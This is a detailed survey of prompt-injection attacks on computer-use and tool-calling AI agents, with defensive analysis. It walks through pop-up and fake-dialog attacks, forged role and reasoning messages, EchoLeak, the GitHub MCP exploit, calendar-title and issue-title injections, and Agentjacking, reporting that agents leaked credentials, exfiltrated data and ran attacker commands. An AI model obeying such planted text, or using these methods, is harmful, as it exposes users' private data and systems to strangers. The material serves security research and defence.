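| Bai and colleagues, all three platforms | Qwen-3.7 | 36.6% |
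| | Qwen-CUA | 16.4% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 15.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.7% |

Some of the older models were safe only because they were less capable. GPT-4o attempted the harmful goal in 92.5% of cases but succeeded in far fewer. In the high-risk cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the right page 15 times out of 50, while Opus 4.5 failed only twice and did far more harm. Opus 4.6 recognised the injection in half the cases and obeyed it in the other half.

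The average for GPT-5.5 combines a 37.2% attack success rate on ownCloud with rates of only about 5% on the other two platforms. The Rocket.Chat results make all four models look more resistant than they are, because none of them completed half of their ordinary tasks there.

The low rate for Opus 4.8 also depends on the attacker using a fixed text. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) revised the injections after each failure, making up to ten attempts on each of 50 cases. The attack success rate rose from 4% to 24% against Opus 4.8 and from 0% to 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

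RedTeamCUA is good evidence that one comment on a website can lead an agent to delete a user's files. It is much weaker evidence about unrelated windows, because the user's task directs the agent to the planted text. An attack can also pass from the web to the operating system without a screen, since an agent that fetched the same forum post through an API and could run shell commands could delete the same folder.

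### Keeping other applications out of view

The obvious remedy is to show the model only the application it needs. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude Code asks the user to approve each application for the session, hides the others while it works, and leaves its own terminal window out of screenshots. Codex can likewise see and operate only the applications the user has allowed, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*.

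Capturing only the browser window helps little in the mailbox example. It removes the chat notification, which accounts for two of the 64 strings that outsiders could have written, but the other 62, from 21 possible authors, are in the webmail page itself. Capturing a single window works best when the target application contains little text from outsiders and the rest of the desktop contains a lot.

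A permission list also slows work across several applications, because the user has to approve each one, and each approval lets in more content. The list may also give different rights to read and to act. Claude Code can look at browsers but not click in them, which limits the damage an injection can do there but still lets the model read it. The list doesn't fully contain actions either. Anthropic notes that clicking a link in an approved mail program can open Chrome even when Chrome isn't approved, although the list can still keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window.

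*CAPED* (2026) describes a finer filter, which runs on the phone and decides which parts of a screenshot the task needs before the screenshot goes to a remote model. In tests, it substantially reduced leaks of private data, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The filter was built for privacy, and an injection in a part of the screen the task needs would still pass through.

A separate machine or account goes further, since the user's windows and notifications never appear on it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use*, calls for a sandboxed environment with a virtual display. The company's consumer desktop product has no such sandbox and works directly on the user's applications. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview in which the agent gets its own account and desktop, with a limited view of what the user is doing. The agent can still ask for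 access to six of the user's folders, including Downloads, where files from strangers tend to end up.

A separate environment limits what the agent can do at first. A new browser profile has no logins, so the agent can't read the user's mail or order from the user's account until someone signs in. Each login brings back some of the exposure, and an agent signed in to both a bank and a webmail service again has access to both in the same environment. Separate profiles therefore suit public research much better than personal errands. The Washington study found the same trade-off. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser and could do the least. Its agent received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user pressed a button to summarise it.

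Silencing notifications takes little effort and closes one channel for injected text, probably the one where a stranger can most easily choose when the text appears. It doesn't block text in open windows, and it interferes with tasks that need a notification, such as one containing a login code.

Software by Wang and colleagues instead lets the agent read several sites but controls where the data goes. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the labels over to whatever the agent writes. If the agent is about to put data from one origin into a page from another, the software stops and prompts the user. In their tests, this cut violations to zero, added 2% to 6% to running time, and caused no measurable loss in completed tasks.

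The check still requires the user's attention, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to earlier research in which people overlooked security warnings or got used to approving them. The check also covers only movement between origins, so an injected comment could still make the agent delete something on the site where the comment appears.

### Several services in one model input

Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend using a structured connection instead of the screen when one is available, mainly because it is faster and more reliable. A structured connection keeps the content of unrelated windows out of the agent's context, but responses from the different services the agent calls still mix there.

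Suppose the user connects the mailbox and an accounting service, and asks the agent to check Norvale's invoice against earlier payments. The agent makes two calls, and each returns only its own service's records, but both results stay in the same model input. If the email body contains an instruction to collect other suppliers' bank details and send them to an outside address, the agent has the access it needs to comply. The accounting service receives a valid request from the user's own agent and has no way to detect that a sentence in an email prompted it. No equivalent of the same-origin policy separates the two services unless the developer adds one.

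An attack described earlier crossed services in this way, when text hidden in a picture made Google's Gemini command-line tool send out data from the user's calendar. The calendar connection correctly returned what the tool asked for, but the attacker's hidden text had prompted the request.

Structured access still has two advantages here. Text from the accounting service enters the model's input only if the agent calls that service, though an injection can make it do so, while a screenshot includes an open accounting window whether or not the task needs it. The program that runs the agent also has a record of which function returned each result, so it can attach a label much like Wang and colleagues' origin labels. A plain screenshot doesn't record which application drew which part.

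However, the label identifies the service, not the author. Emails from Norvale and from a stranger both come from the mail service, so a rule based on services would treat them alike. The rule could still stop accounting data from leaving by email, no matter who asked for it, but it would also stop the agent from answering Norvale's question about a late payment unless the user approved the message.

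The simplest protection is to connect fewer services for each task. If the agent is connected only to the mailbox, a malicious invoice can't be used to steal accounting data, but the agent also can't check the invoice against earlier payments.

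## Screen content that imitates system dialogs, the user or the agent's tools

Some attackers don't hide the source of their injected instructions. A hotel reviewer might add a line asking AI assistants to recommend the hotel, and a model that reads it can tell that it belongs to the review. In impersonation, the attacker disguises who wrote the content. The same reviewer could make the line look like a notice from the booking site, a dialog from the operating system, a message from the user or the output of one of the agent's own tools.

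AI companies train their models to rank the sources of text, so that the developer and the user can give orders while web pages and tool results only supply information. A model that keeps to this ranking will ignore the open request. Impersonation turns the ranking to the attacker's advantage, because a model that takes a stranger's text for the user's will obey it precisely by keeping to the ranking. (An invoice with an inflated total is a different matter. If Norvale Paper really sent it, the email is false, but nobody is impersonating anyone.)

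### Pixels carry no mark of origin

The operating system tracks which program drew each window, but a screenshot keeps only the colours. In text/plain's *The Line of Death* (2017), Eric Lawrence, who had worked on Microsoft's Internet Explorer, explains that an attacker who controls a block of pixels can make it look like anything, including the program that displays it. A browser controls the strip at the top of its window and the website controls everything below, so the site can show a picture of an entire second browser window, complete with address bar and padlock. Staff in a large financial company's security department once passed such a picture around without noticing the trick. Lawrence noticed only because the fake window had the styling of a different version of Windows.

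Ye, Smith and Anthony, in *Trusted Paths for Browsers*, built working imitations of early-2000s browser windows. They could not draw over the browser's real bars, so they opened a window with all the bars switched off and filled it with a web page that showed images of bars. The buttons reacted to the mouse, and in the Netscape version a click on the security icon opened a forged certificate.

Full-screen mode is worse because the site also controls the top strip. Browsers show a short notice explaining how to leave the mode, and Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* warns that if an attacker covers it, no trustworthy pixels remain on the screen. Lawrence thought phones had hardly any trustworthy pixels, because their screens are too small to reserve space for them.

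An accessibility tree of the whole desktop makes it easier to identify a fake system dialog in a web page, because the tree normally lists each element under the application that owns it and so shows the dialog as part of the browser. Within a single page, though, the tree rarely shows whether text came from the site or from a visitor.

### The trusted path

A long-standing defense against fake login screens is the trusted path, a channel that assures users they are dealing with the system itself and not with a program that imitates it. The term goes back to the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book.

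One way to build a trusted path is a key sequence that no application can intercept, such as Ctrl+Alt+Delete in Windows NT. Only the operating system responds to it, so the login screen that follows is genuine. Another way is to reserve part of the screen. Ye and colleagues describe workstations for classified data that kept a strip at the bottom of the display, whose colour showed the security level of the active window. Their own design gave browser windows thick borders that changed style at random moments, always matching a reference window. A website couldn't predict the changes, so the border of a fake window would soon stop matching.

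Windows also protects the prompt that asks for administrator rights. By default, the prompt appears on a separate "secure desktop" that only Windows processes can access, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*. Microsoft's *User Account Control* adds that nothing on that desktop runs at the user's privilege level.

All of these depend on something outside the picture, so a screenshot loses them. A person who presses Ctrl+Alt+Delete knows that the keys went to the operating system. The model can only send the keys through another program, and the result comes back as another image. A reserved strip helps only if the screenshot includes it, which a capture of one window does not, and if the model takes into account that no page can draw there. Random borders expose a fake only over time, because a border has one of two styles in a single frame and a forgery would match the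 reference window about half the time.

An ordinary screenshot program runs with the user's privileges, so it can't capture a real administrator prompt on the secure desktop. If an administrator prompt appears in the agent's screenshot and the machine has its default settings, the prompt is probably fake. The software around the model can use this rule, but the pixels alone don't reveal that the prompt is fake. The rule fails when the screenshot comes from outside the machine, for example from the software that hosts a virtual machine, which can capture both real and fake prompts.

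### The pop-up study

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) tested how readily agents click on pop-ups that experienced users ignore. Each pop-up had a headline summarising the user's task, an instruction to click at a given position, and a button marked "OK". For agents that also read an accessibility tree, the pop-up's alt text repeated the headline and the instruction. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew what the user had asked for.

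The researchers used 50 easy desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld and 72 easy website tasks from VisualWebArena. They tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, clicks on the pop-up made up 92.7% of the attacked agents' actions on OSWorld and 73.1% on VisualWebArena. These are shares of steps rather than tasks. A click had no effect, and the pop-up returned at the next step if there was room for it, so a single agent could add many clicks to the total. Under attack, no agent completed more than 10% of the OSWorld tasks.

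The variations are more informative than the averages. The table gives the share of steps in which the agent clicked, for GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. "Tagged" agents received screenshots with numbered elements and an accessibility tree.

| | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, tagged | VisualWebArena, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pop-up | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| "Advertisement" in place of "OK" | 66.5% | 77.9% | 56.7% |
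| Virus warning in place of the user's task | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Attacker guesses the task from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Pop-up without text | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| System prompt says to ignore pop-ups | 95.9% | 93.4% | 60.3% |
| System prompt also says to ignore clicking instructions | 52.0% | 72.3% | 60.2% |

The models almost never clicked blank pop-ups, so the clicks depended on the text. The "Advertisement" row comes closest to measuring the effect of disguise, because the label shows that the pop-up came from an advertiser. Adding the label lowered the click rate by 27, 14 and 5 percentage points, but most of the clicks remained. Knowing the user's task helped the attacker more than hiding the pop-up's origin did. These models followed instructions on the screen fairly indiscriminately, and disguise increased the click rate further.

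Repeating the warning at every step worked better than putting it in the system prompt. With the repeated warning, GPT-4 Turbo, working from screenshots on OSWorld, clicked pop-ups in only 5.9% of steps, but it clicked at least once in 32% of tasks. It completed 8% of the tasks, compared with 18% without pop-ups. When the researchers dropped two words from the pop-up's instruction, the share of tasks with a click rose to 44%.

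Later work made the pop-ups more realistic. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) placed them in advertising banners, where an outsider can buy space. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) generates each pop-up from the agent's last three screenshots and gives it working accept and refuse buttons. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent accepts, which is a fairer test than using a pop-up that can't be closed. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026), the agent's own vision model writes fake permission requests and notification banners to suit the open app. VPI-Bench compares agents that see the rendered page with agents that read its structure. *LaSM* (2025) notes that pop-ups had got past ordinary safety prompts, and proposes rescaling layers inside the model as a defence.

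The 2024 click rates are now out of date. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all the fixed injections in RedTeamCUA, though those were text on web pages, not fake dialogs.

### The Visual Confused Deputy

A pop-up changes which button the agent chooses. An attacker can also leave the choice alone and change what lies under the cursor. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, define this failure as a click whose coordinates land on a different element from the one the model meant to press. They name three causes:

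- the model misjudges where a button is;
- something alters the screenshot before the model receives it;
- the screen changes between the screenshot and the click.

An agent can misjudge positions on the screen without any attacker involved, and developers usually treat these errors as a performance problem. Liu and colleagues argue that they are also a security problem, because an error an attacker causes deliberately looks just like an ordinary one.

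One example is a dashboard for security analysts, with one button that acknowledges an alert and another that resets administrator credentials. The attacker controls the program that passes screenshots to the model and uses eight lines of code to swap the images of the two buttons, so a model that chose the harmless button would click on the dangerous one. In the demonstration, a script stood in for the model and clicked where a model would have clicked, and the real reset dialog opened.

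This attacker is much stronger than one who can only write content. Whoever controls that program could send the click without involving the model, though the swap leaves a log that looks like an honest mistake. Clickjacking gets a similar result with less access. A web page loads another site in a frame and covers it, so a click meant for the visible page lands on the hidden site.

The proposed defence runs outside the agent and checks every click. It compares a small crop of the screen around the click with stored images of permitted and restricted buttons, and compares the model's written reasoning with descriptions of permitted and restricted actions. If either comparison suggests the click is dangerous, the software blocks it. The check takes about 14 milliseconds.

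Liu and colleagues tested this defence on 260 screenshots of professional software, with one correct and three simulated wrong clicks for each. The best combination blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. It therefore stopped about one correct click in nine, which would be tiresome in a long task. In 20 other scenarios, safe and dangerous actions used identical grey buttons. The image comparison caught none of the dangerous actions. The reasoning comparison caught all of them because the harmful purpose, such as sending stolen keys, was explicit in the reasoning.

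The check is much better suited to catching misplaced clicks than fake system dialogs. If a web page draws a convincing system dialog, the crop shows an ordinary "OK" button and the deceived model's reasoning describes a routine step, so both comparisons would probably let the click through. To catch swapped buttons, the check also has to take its own screenshot, because the altered one would show the harmless button in the crop.

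### BioShocking

LayerX's *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (June 2026) describes BioShocking, an attack named after a video game whose hero accepts a false reality. LayerX's researchers tried it on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The company sells protection for AI browsers and advertises its security platform beside the findings, so it gains from alarming results.

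The user opens the attacker's page and asks the agent to play the puzzle on it. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent has adapted, the next step is to open an address on the same site and copy the text there. That address redirects to the user's code repository on GitHub, where the user is logged in. In the test, the repository held login credentials in a plain text file, and all six products copied them and handed them over as part of the game.

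Only the address that seems to belong to the game but leads to GitHub is impersonation in the strict sense. The rest of the page makes clear who wrote it but misrepresents the situation. LayerX thinks the agents dropped their safety rules because they had stopped treating the setting as real. They may also have complied because the user had asked them to win the game, which gave the game's instructions some of the user's authority. LayerX doesn't describe a run without the wrong answers, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

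Comet and the Claude extension both refused the simple injected instructions in the University of Washington study but complied here, which shows that an agent's refusal in one setting may be weak evidence that it will refuse in another.

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, Anthropic attempted a fix that failed, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) and *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) repeat this account without statements from the vendors. LayerX reported the attack to Anthropic in January 2026 and to the other five vendors in October 2025, so the original tests were at least five months old by publication. LayerX mainly recommends that agents ask the user before reading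 anything from a logged-in account, which would have interrupted this attack however the page framed it.

### Forged messages in a tool result

In structured API responses, the equivalent of a fake dialog is a fake message. A conversation with a model consists of messages, each with a role: system (the developer's instructions), user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. A tool result may contain text formatted to look like a separate message. *SoK* (2026) lists forms of this, including false role labels, a forged user message, a forged reply in which the assistant has already agreed to the attacker's request, and a forged result from another tool.

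Suppose the body of Norvale's email contains text laid out like a second JSON record with a different amount. A program that reads the `amount` field still gets 1,840.00, because the parser tracks where the body begins and ends. But the model receives everything as text and may mistake the fake record for a real one.

Software can stop a forged message from becoming a real one at the point where it prepares the model's input:

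1. The application stores the conversation as separate messages, each with its role.
2. A chat template joins them into one sequence and marks the boundaries with reserved tokens, which have no other use.
3. The tokenizer turns the text into tokens. It should produce reserved tokens only for the template's own markers. If an email happens to spell out a marker, its characters should become ordinary text tokens.

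This is the closest thing language models have to a parameterised database query, but some software skips the last precaution. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, converts a marker inside a tool result into the real reserved token. An option in Hugging Face's tokenizers prevents this conversion.

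Zhan and colleagues measured the option's effect by sending the same forged text encoded as reserved tokens and as ordinary tokens. They added tokens elsewhere in the reserved version to match the length of the ordinary one, so that length could not explain the difference. An attack succeeded if the model called the attacker's tool. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, ordinary tokens lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B the drop was only 8 points, because the model recognised the forged message from its wording while reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the drop grew to 50 points.

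The option covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special, and many configurations omit the markers around tool output, where an agent reads text from strangers. Of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, 255 have this gap. An attacker can also try to get around the option by finding ordinary tokens that the model represents almost like reserved ones. Zhan and colleagues found such tokens for three of the four model families, and on Llama-3.1 the closest one made the attack work again.

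### Why the model may accept the imitation anyway

Correct tokenization guarantees that the boundary is present in the input, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) placed forged user messages in the tool results given to leading commercial models, using only text that resembled the markers. They compared how often each model carried out a malicious task when the forged message requested it with how often it did so when the real user asked. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office tools.

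| Model | Real user asks | Forged message asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

A ratio near 100% means the model gave the forgery as much authority as the user. In a second test, where the user's and the attacker's tasks were both harmless, the forgery succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

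The setup favoured the attacker because the tools inserted the forged text unchanged. A service that filters or rewrites suspicious characters would break some forgeries. JSON encoding incidentally does a little of this by replacing line breaks and quotation marks inside strings with escape codes, but it leaves most other characters unchanged.

Edelman and colleagues attribute the result to how models learn. In ordinary training data, the reserved tokens, layout and style of a message all point to the same author, so a model can do well by relying on any of them. They separated the cues by asking models whether a snippet came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever misled by style but failed on fake markers, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by style. Training against one weakness did little to fix the other. After training against misleading style, Qwen3.5-27B was still misled by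 imitations of its own markers.

Attackers can also forge the model's private reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* describes an agent with command-line access that was asked to summarise a web page. The researchers had hidden an instruction on the page to upload a file of secrets. The instruction alone worked in 0% to 2% of attempts on most of the models tested and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the upload was fine, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

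Related tests in a chat setting show that the attack's success depended much more on the style of the forged reasoning than on its argument. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Rewriting the forged reasoning in a neutral style cut success from 61% to 10%. The tests used models from 2025, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

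The software around the model does track the true role of every token, and Edelman and colleagues built a detector that uses this information. They first tried asking the model who had sent each passage, but an injection could tell it how to answer. They then trained role probes like those in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. If the probes classify part of a tool result as the user's text, the software raises an alarm. The probes separated clean conversations from forged ones almost perfectly, even when the forgeries were written to fool the question-and-answer version. They can't catch an injection that doesn't imitate another role.

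A screenshot gives such a detector less to compare. It could still flag text in the image that the model mistakes for the user's. But the whole image has a single role label, tool result, which is correct whether the image shows a genuine system dialog or a web page's imitation of one.

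## Free-text fields in API responses as carriers of instructions

A screenshot reaches the model as one image, whereas an API response is divided into fields that a program can check before the model reads them. The program usually checks the response against a schema, which specifies the required fields and the type of value each may hold. For the mailbox record, the schema would restrict typed fields such as `amount` to values of the correct type but allow any text in free-text fields such as `body`.

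Suppose a stranger sends the user an email that looks like an invoice and ends with a request to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The email's record passes schema validation because the body only has to be a string, though the same request would fail in a numeric field such as `amount`. A schema therefore keeps instructions out only of fields whose required format can't hold them. Reddy and Gujral (2025) likewise argue in *EchoLeak* that schema validation can't reliably stop prompt injection, because natural language has no fixed structure to validate.

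### What an outsider can write in each kind of field

| Kind of field | Example | What an outsider can put there |
|---|---|---|
| Number | amount due | a false figure |
| Date | date of the invoice | a false date |
| Fixed list | "paid", "unpaid" or "overdue" | the wrong item |
| Short identifier | customer number, email address | nothing if the service assigns it, a few joined words if the outsider chooses it |
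| Name | sender's display name, file name | a short sentence, sometimes a long one |
| Subject or title | email subject, calendar event | a complete instruction with a web address |
| Body or description | email text, bug report | pages of text, with the instruction repeated in several wordings |

As in the mailbox example, the top three rows leave no room for an instruction. The schema often doesn't show which fields could carry one, because it may declare identifiers, names, subjects and bodies all as strings. Someone who knows the service has to work out who writes each field.

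Attackers prefer long fields when they have the choice, though attacks have also worked from a single line. Salesforce Ben reports that the security company Noma compared the fields of a Salesforce web form for sales enquiries and judged the description field ideal. That field holds 42,000 characters, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*.

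### An email body: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats through Microsoft Graph, an interface to that data. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that one email could make it leak a company's secrets. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack worked:

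1. The attacker sent an employee a long email with sections on many office topics and repeated the instructions in each section. This made Copilot's search more likely to retrieve the email, whatever the employee asked about.
2. The instructions addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection detector let them through.
3. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the email entered the model's input alongside internal documents. The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address.
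4. Copilot's answer included an image at that address. A filter should have removed it, but missed one variant of the notation for links and images.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved domains, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list. That service then contacted the attacker's server, with the secret in the address.

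The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025 and knew of no attacks that had harmed customers. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

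That paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The attacker hid text in an email telling the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not see it. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another Copilot leak, in which the instructions came from a parameter in a link, so the user had to click once. The attack also relied on two ordinary web vulnerabilities, much as EchoLeak relied on the Teams service.

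### A bug report: MCP and GitHub

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. A service offers its tools through an MCP server, a program that lists each tool's name, description and arguments. The agent's software puts this list into the model's input. When the model calls a tool, the server runs it, often through the service's ordinary API, and returns the result. GitHub's server lets agents read code and manage issues, according to Securing Intelligence's *Exploiting the Model Context Protocol* (2025). MCP standardises the exchange but does not restrict the content of strings in a result.

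Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on a user with a public repository and several private ones. The attacker filed an issue on the public repository, as anyone with a GitHub account can. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent found the attacker's issue, read the private repositories and published information from them in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The leaked information included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

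Every tool in this attack was genuine and worked as designed. Claude Desktop, the application running the agent, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow". It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own security product can enforce. It also argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone by changing its server.

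GitHub has since added several protections. In August, GitHub (2025) described a scan that checks what agents send to tools for secrets such as access tokens. It doesn't stop leaks of other data, so the salary would still have got out. In December, GitHub (2025) announced a way to switch on only the tools an agent needs, content sanitisation, and an optional lockdown mode. According to its documentation, in lockdown mode GitHub returns an issue or comment from a public repository only if its author has permission to change the code.

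Lockdown mode can discard strangers' text before the model reads it because GitHub records the author of each item in a separate field. Aikido reports that in versions up to 1.0.2 this check could wrongly let untrusted content through. Lockdown mode also hides the bug reports that a public project's maintainers most want from outsiders. Restricting access causes less inconvenience when the agent works on only one project. Defra's *GitHub Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from a British government department, requires access tokens limited to specific repositories when the server runs locally.

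### Instructions in a tool's description

A tool's description is also a free-text field, and the model reads it before calling any tool. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions in the description. For example, the attacker could write in a calculator's description that every calculation must include the contents of a private file as an extra argument. The attacker could also add instructions for using other tools, which can work even if the model never calls the calculator.

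This attacker has to write or alter the tool, which the threat model used here excludes because it assumes an honest operator. Any stranger with an account could carry out the attack on GitHub. Tool descriptions are also easier to check than emails because there are few of them and they rarely change. A person can review each one when connecting the server, and the agent's software can flag later changes for another review.

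### Names, titles and error messages

Names and titles are easy to overlook because they look like labels rather than content. A developer may filter the text of documents but pass the file names to the model unchanged. An agent also reads names and titles early in a task, since it usually has to list files or emails before opening one.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) planted instructions in email subjects, calendar event titles and the names of shared files. In most of their demonstrations, the attacker sent an invitation and the user later asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events. The calendar tool then returned the event title containing the instructions. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts, including deleting events, opening smart windows and streaming the user's video through Zoom.

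Google had tried to keep the assistant's parts separate. Each had its own private context, and only a central model could start another part. But the calendar part's output went back to the central model with the planted title in it. The title told the central model to wait until the user typed an everyday phrase, such as "thank you", and then call the tool that controls the home. (The titles also imitated the markers around tool output, a form of the forgery described earlier.)

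The attacker needed the user's email address and, depending on the calendar's settings, might have had to be a known contact. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* explains that the calendar showed only five events, so a sixth could be hidden behind "Show more" while Gemini still read its title. In that case, the structured response included text that a screenshot would have missed.

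Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks in February 2025. Google responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better injection detectors, but invitations can still have free-text titles.

*Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes a 2026 case in which a GitHub issue title could carry instructions to an agent. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding tool, had set up a Claude agent to sort new issues, and the workflow pasted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, among the developers' own instructions. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent, which was allowed to run shell commands. In a copy of the project, a malicious title made Claude Opus 4.5 install the attacker's code in every test.

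The rest of the attack used conventional techniques. The attacker's code could replace files in a cache that the nightly release job also used, and that job held the credentials for publishing new versions. The researcher reported the problem on January 1, got no useful answer, and published it on February 9. Cline removed the agent the same day and tried to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong token. Eight days later, someone used the token that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed another program, OpenClaw. Cline revoked the token that day and said OpenClaw was not malicious.

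According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the unknown actor reportedly exploited the prompt injection. The researcher was less sure, calling the issue-sorting agent only the most obvious entry point. If the actor did get in through that agent, one line of text led to a real attack on software that developers were using.

Error messages often repeat text from outside the software, though they appear to come from the software. A "file not found" message, for instance, usually contains the file's name. Error messages are also a good place for an attacker's instructions, because an agent is supposed to act when it encounters an error.

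*Agentjacking* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Tenet demonstrated on Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites publish an address where visitors' browsers can send these reports, so an attacker can send a fake one. Tenet put instructions in the message field and in a field for background information, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to investigate recent errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the attacker's command. Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose addresses accepted such reports.

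The developer's request gives the agent a reason to follow a suggested repair. Tenet says in Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the agent can't tell whether a real crash produced the report. After Tenet reported the attack in June 2026, Sentry added a filter for one specific string, according to VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*. The filter does little to stop attackers who use different text.

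### Text that stays in the system

Many of these fields belong to records that a service stores, so an attacker can write the text once and the service will return it to everyone who later requests the record. This resembles stored cross-site scripting, in which a site saves an attacker's code and each visitor's browser runs it. With agents, the text stays in the record and can later reach a reader with more access, or an agent that the company hadn't installed when the attacker wrote it.

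In the ForcedLeak attack, Salesforce's form saved an enquiry as a customer record. When an employee later asked the company's agent, Agentforce, about the enquiry, the agent read the description, collected other customers' data and sent it out. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the data went to a domain that Salesforce still trusted, although its registration had expired and anyone could buy it for as little as five dollars.

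Salesforce patched that flaw, but researchers later used a public enquiry form to make Agentforce send customer data by email. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports this attack and a similar one through a SharePoint form connected to Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft has also patched its flaw, which Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists with a severity of 7.5. Blocking one way to send data doesn't remove the stored text, which may still work if the agent gains another.

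Copying makes stored text harder to trace. Suppose a stranger's email contains an injected sentence, and an agent includes that sentence when it summarises the email in a support ticket. The ticket system may record the agent or its user as the author, so a filter that accepts text from employees will let the sentence through. To prevent this, the software has to copy the original author's name along with the text.

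An agent's memory can hold an injection even longer. Nassi and colleagues describe attacks in which a message makes Gemini save an instruction to its long-term memory, where it can affect later conversations that don't involve the original message. Another researcher had already shown this in Gemini's web application. A calendar invitation persists less reliably. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that it can take effect whenever the user asks about events but isn't guaranteed to. Deleting the invitation removes that source, but any instruction saved to memory has to be deleted separately.

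### Position in a chain of tool calls

An injection can work only if the agent reads it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tests how much an injection's position in a sequence of tool calls matters. Each of the 20 scenarios had a planned sequence of three calls, such as finding a file, reading it and writing a note. Rashidi planted an instruction in the result of one call and varied which call from run to run. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a tool that takes actions.

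The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 runs for each position.

| Position of the injected result | Runs that reached it | Successful attacks | Attack success rate over all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

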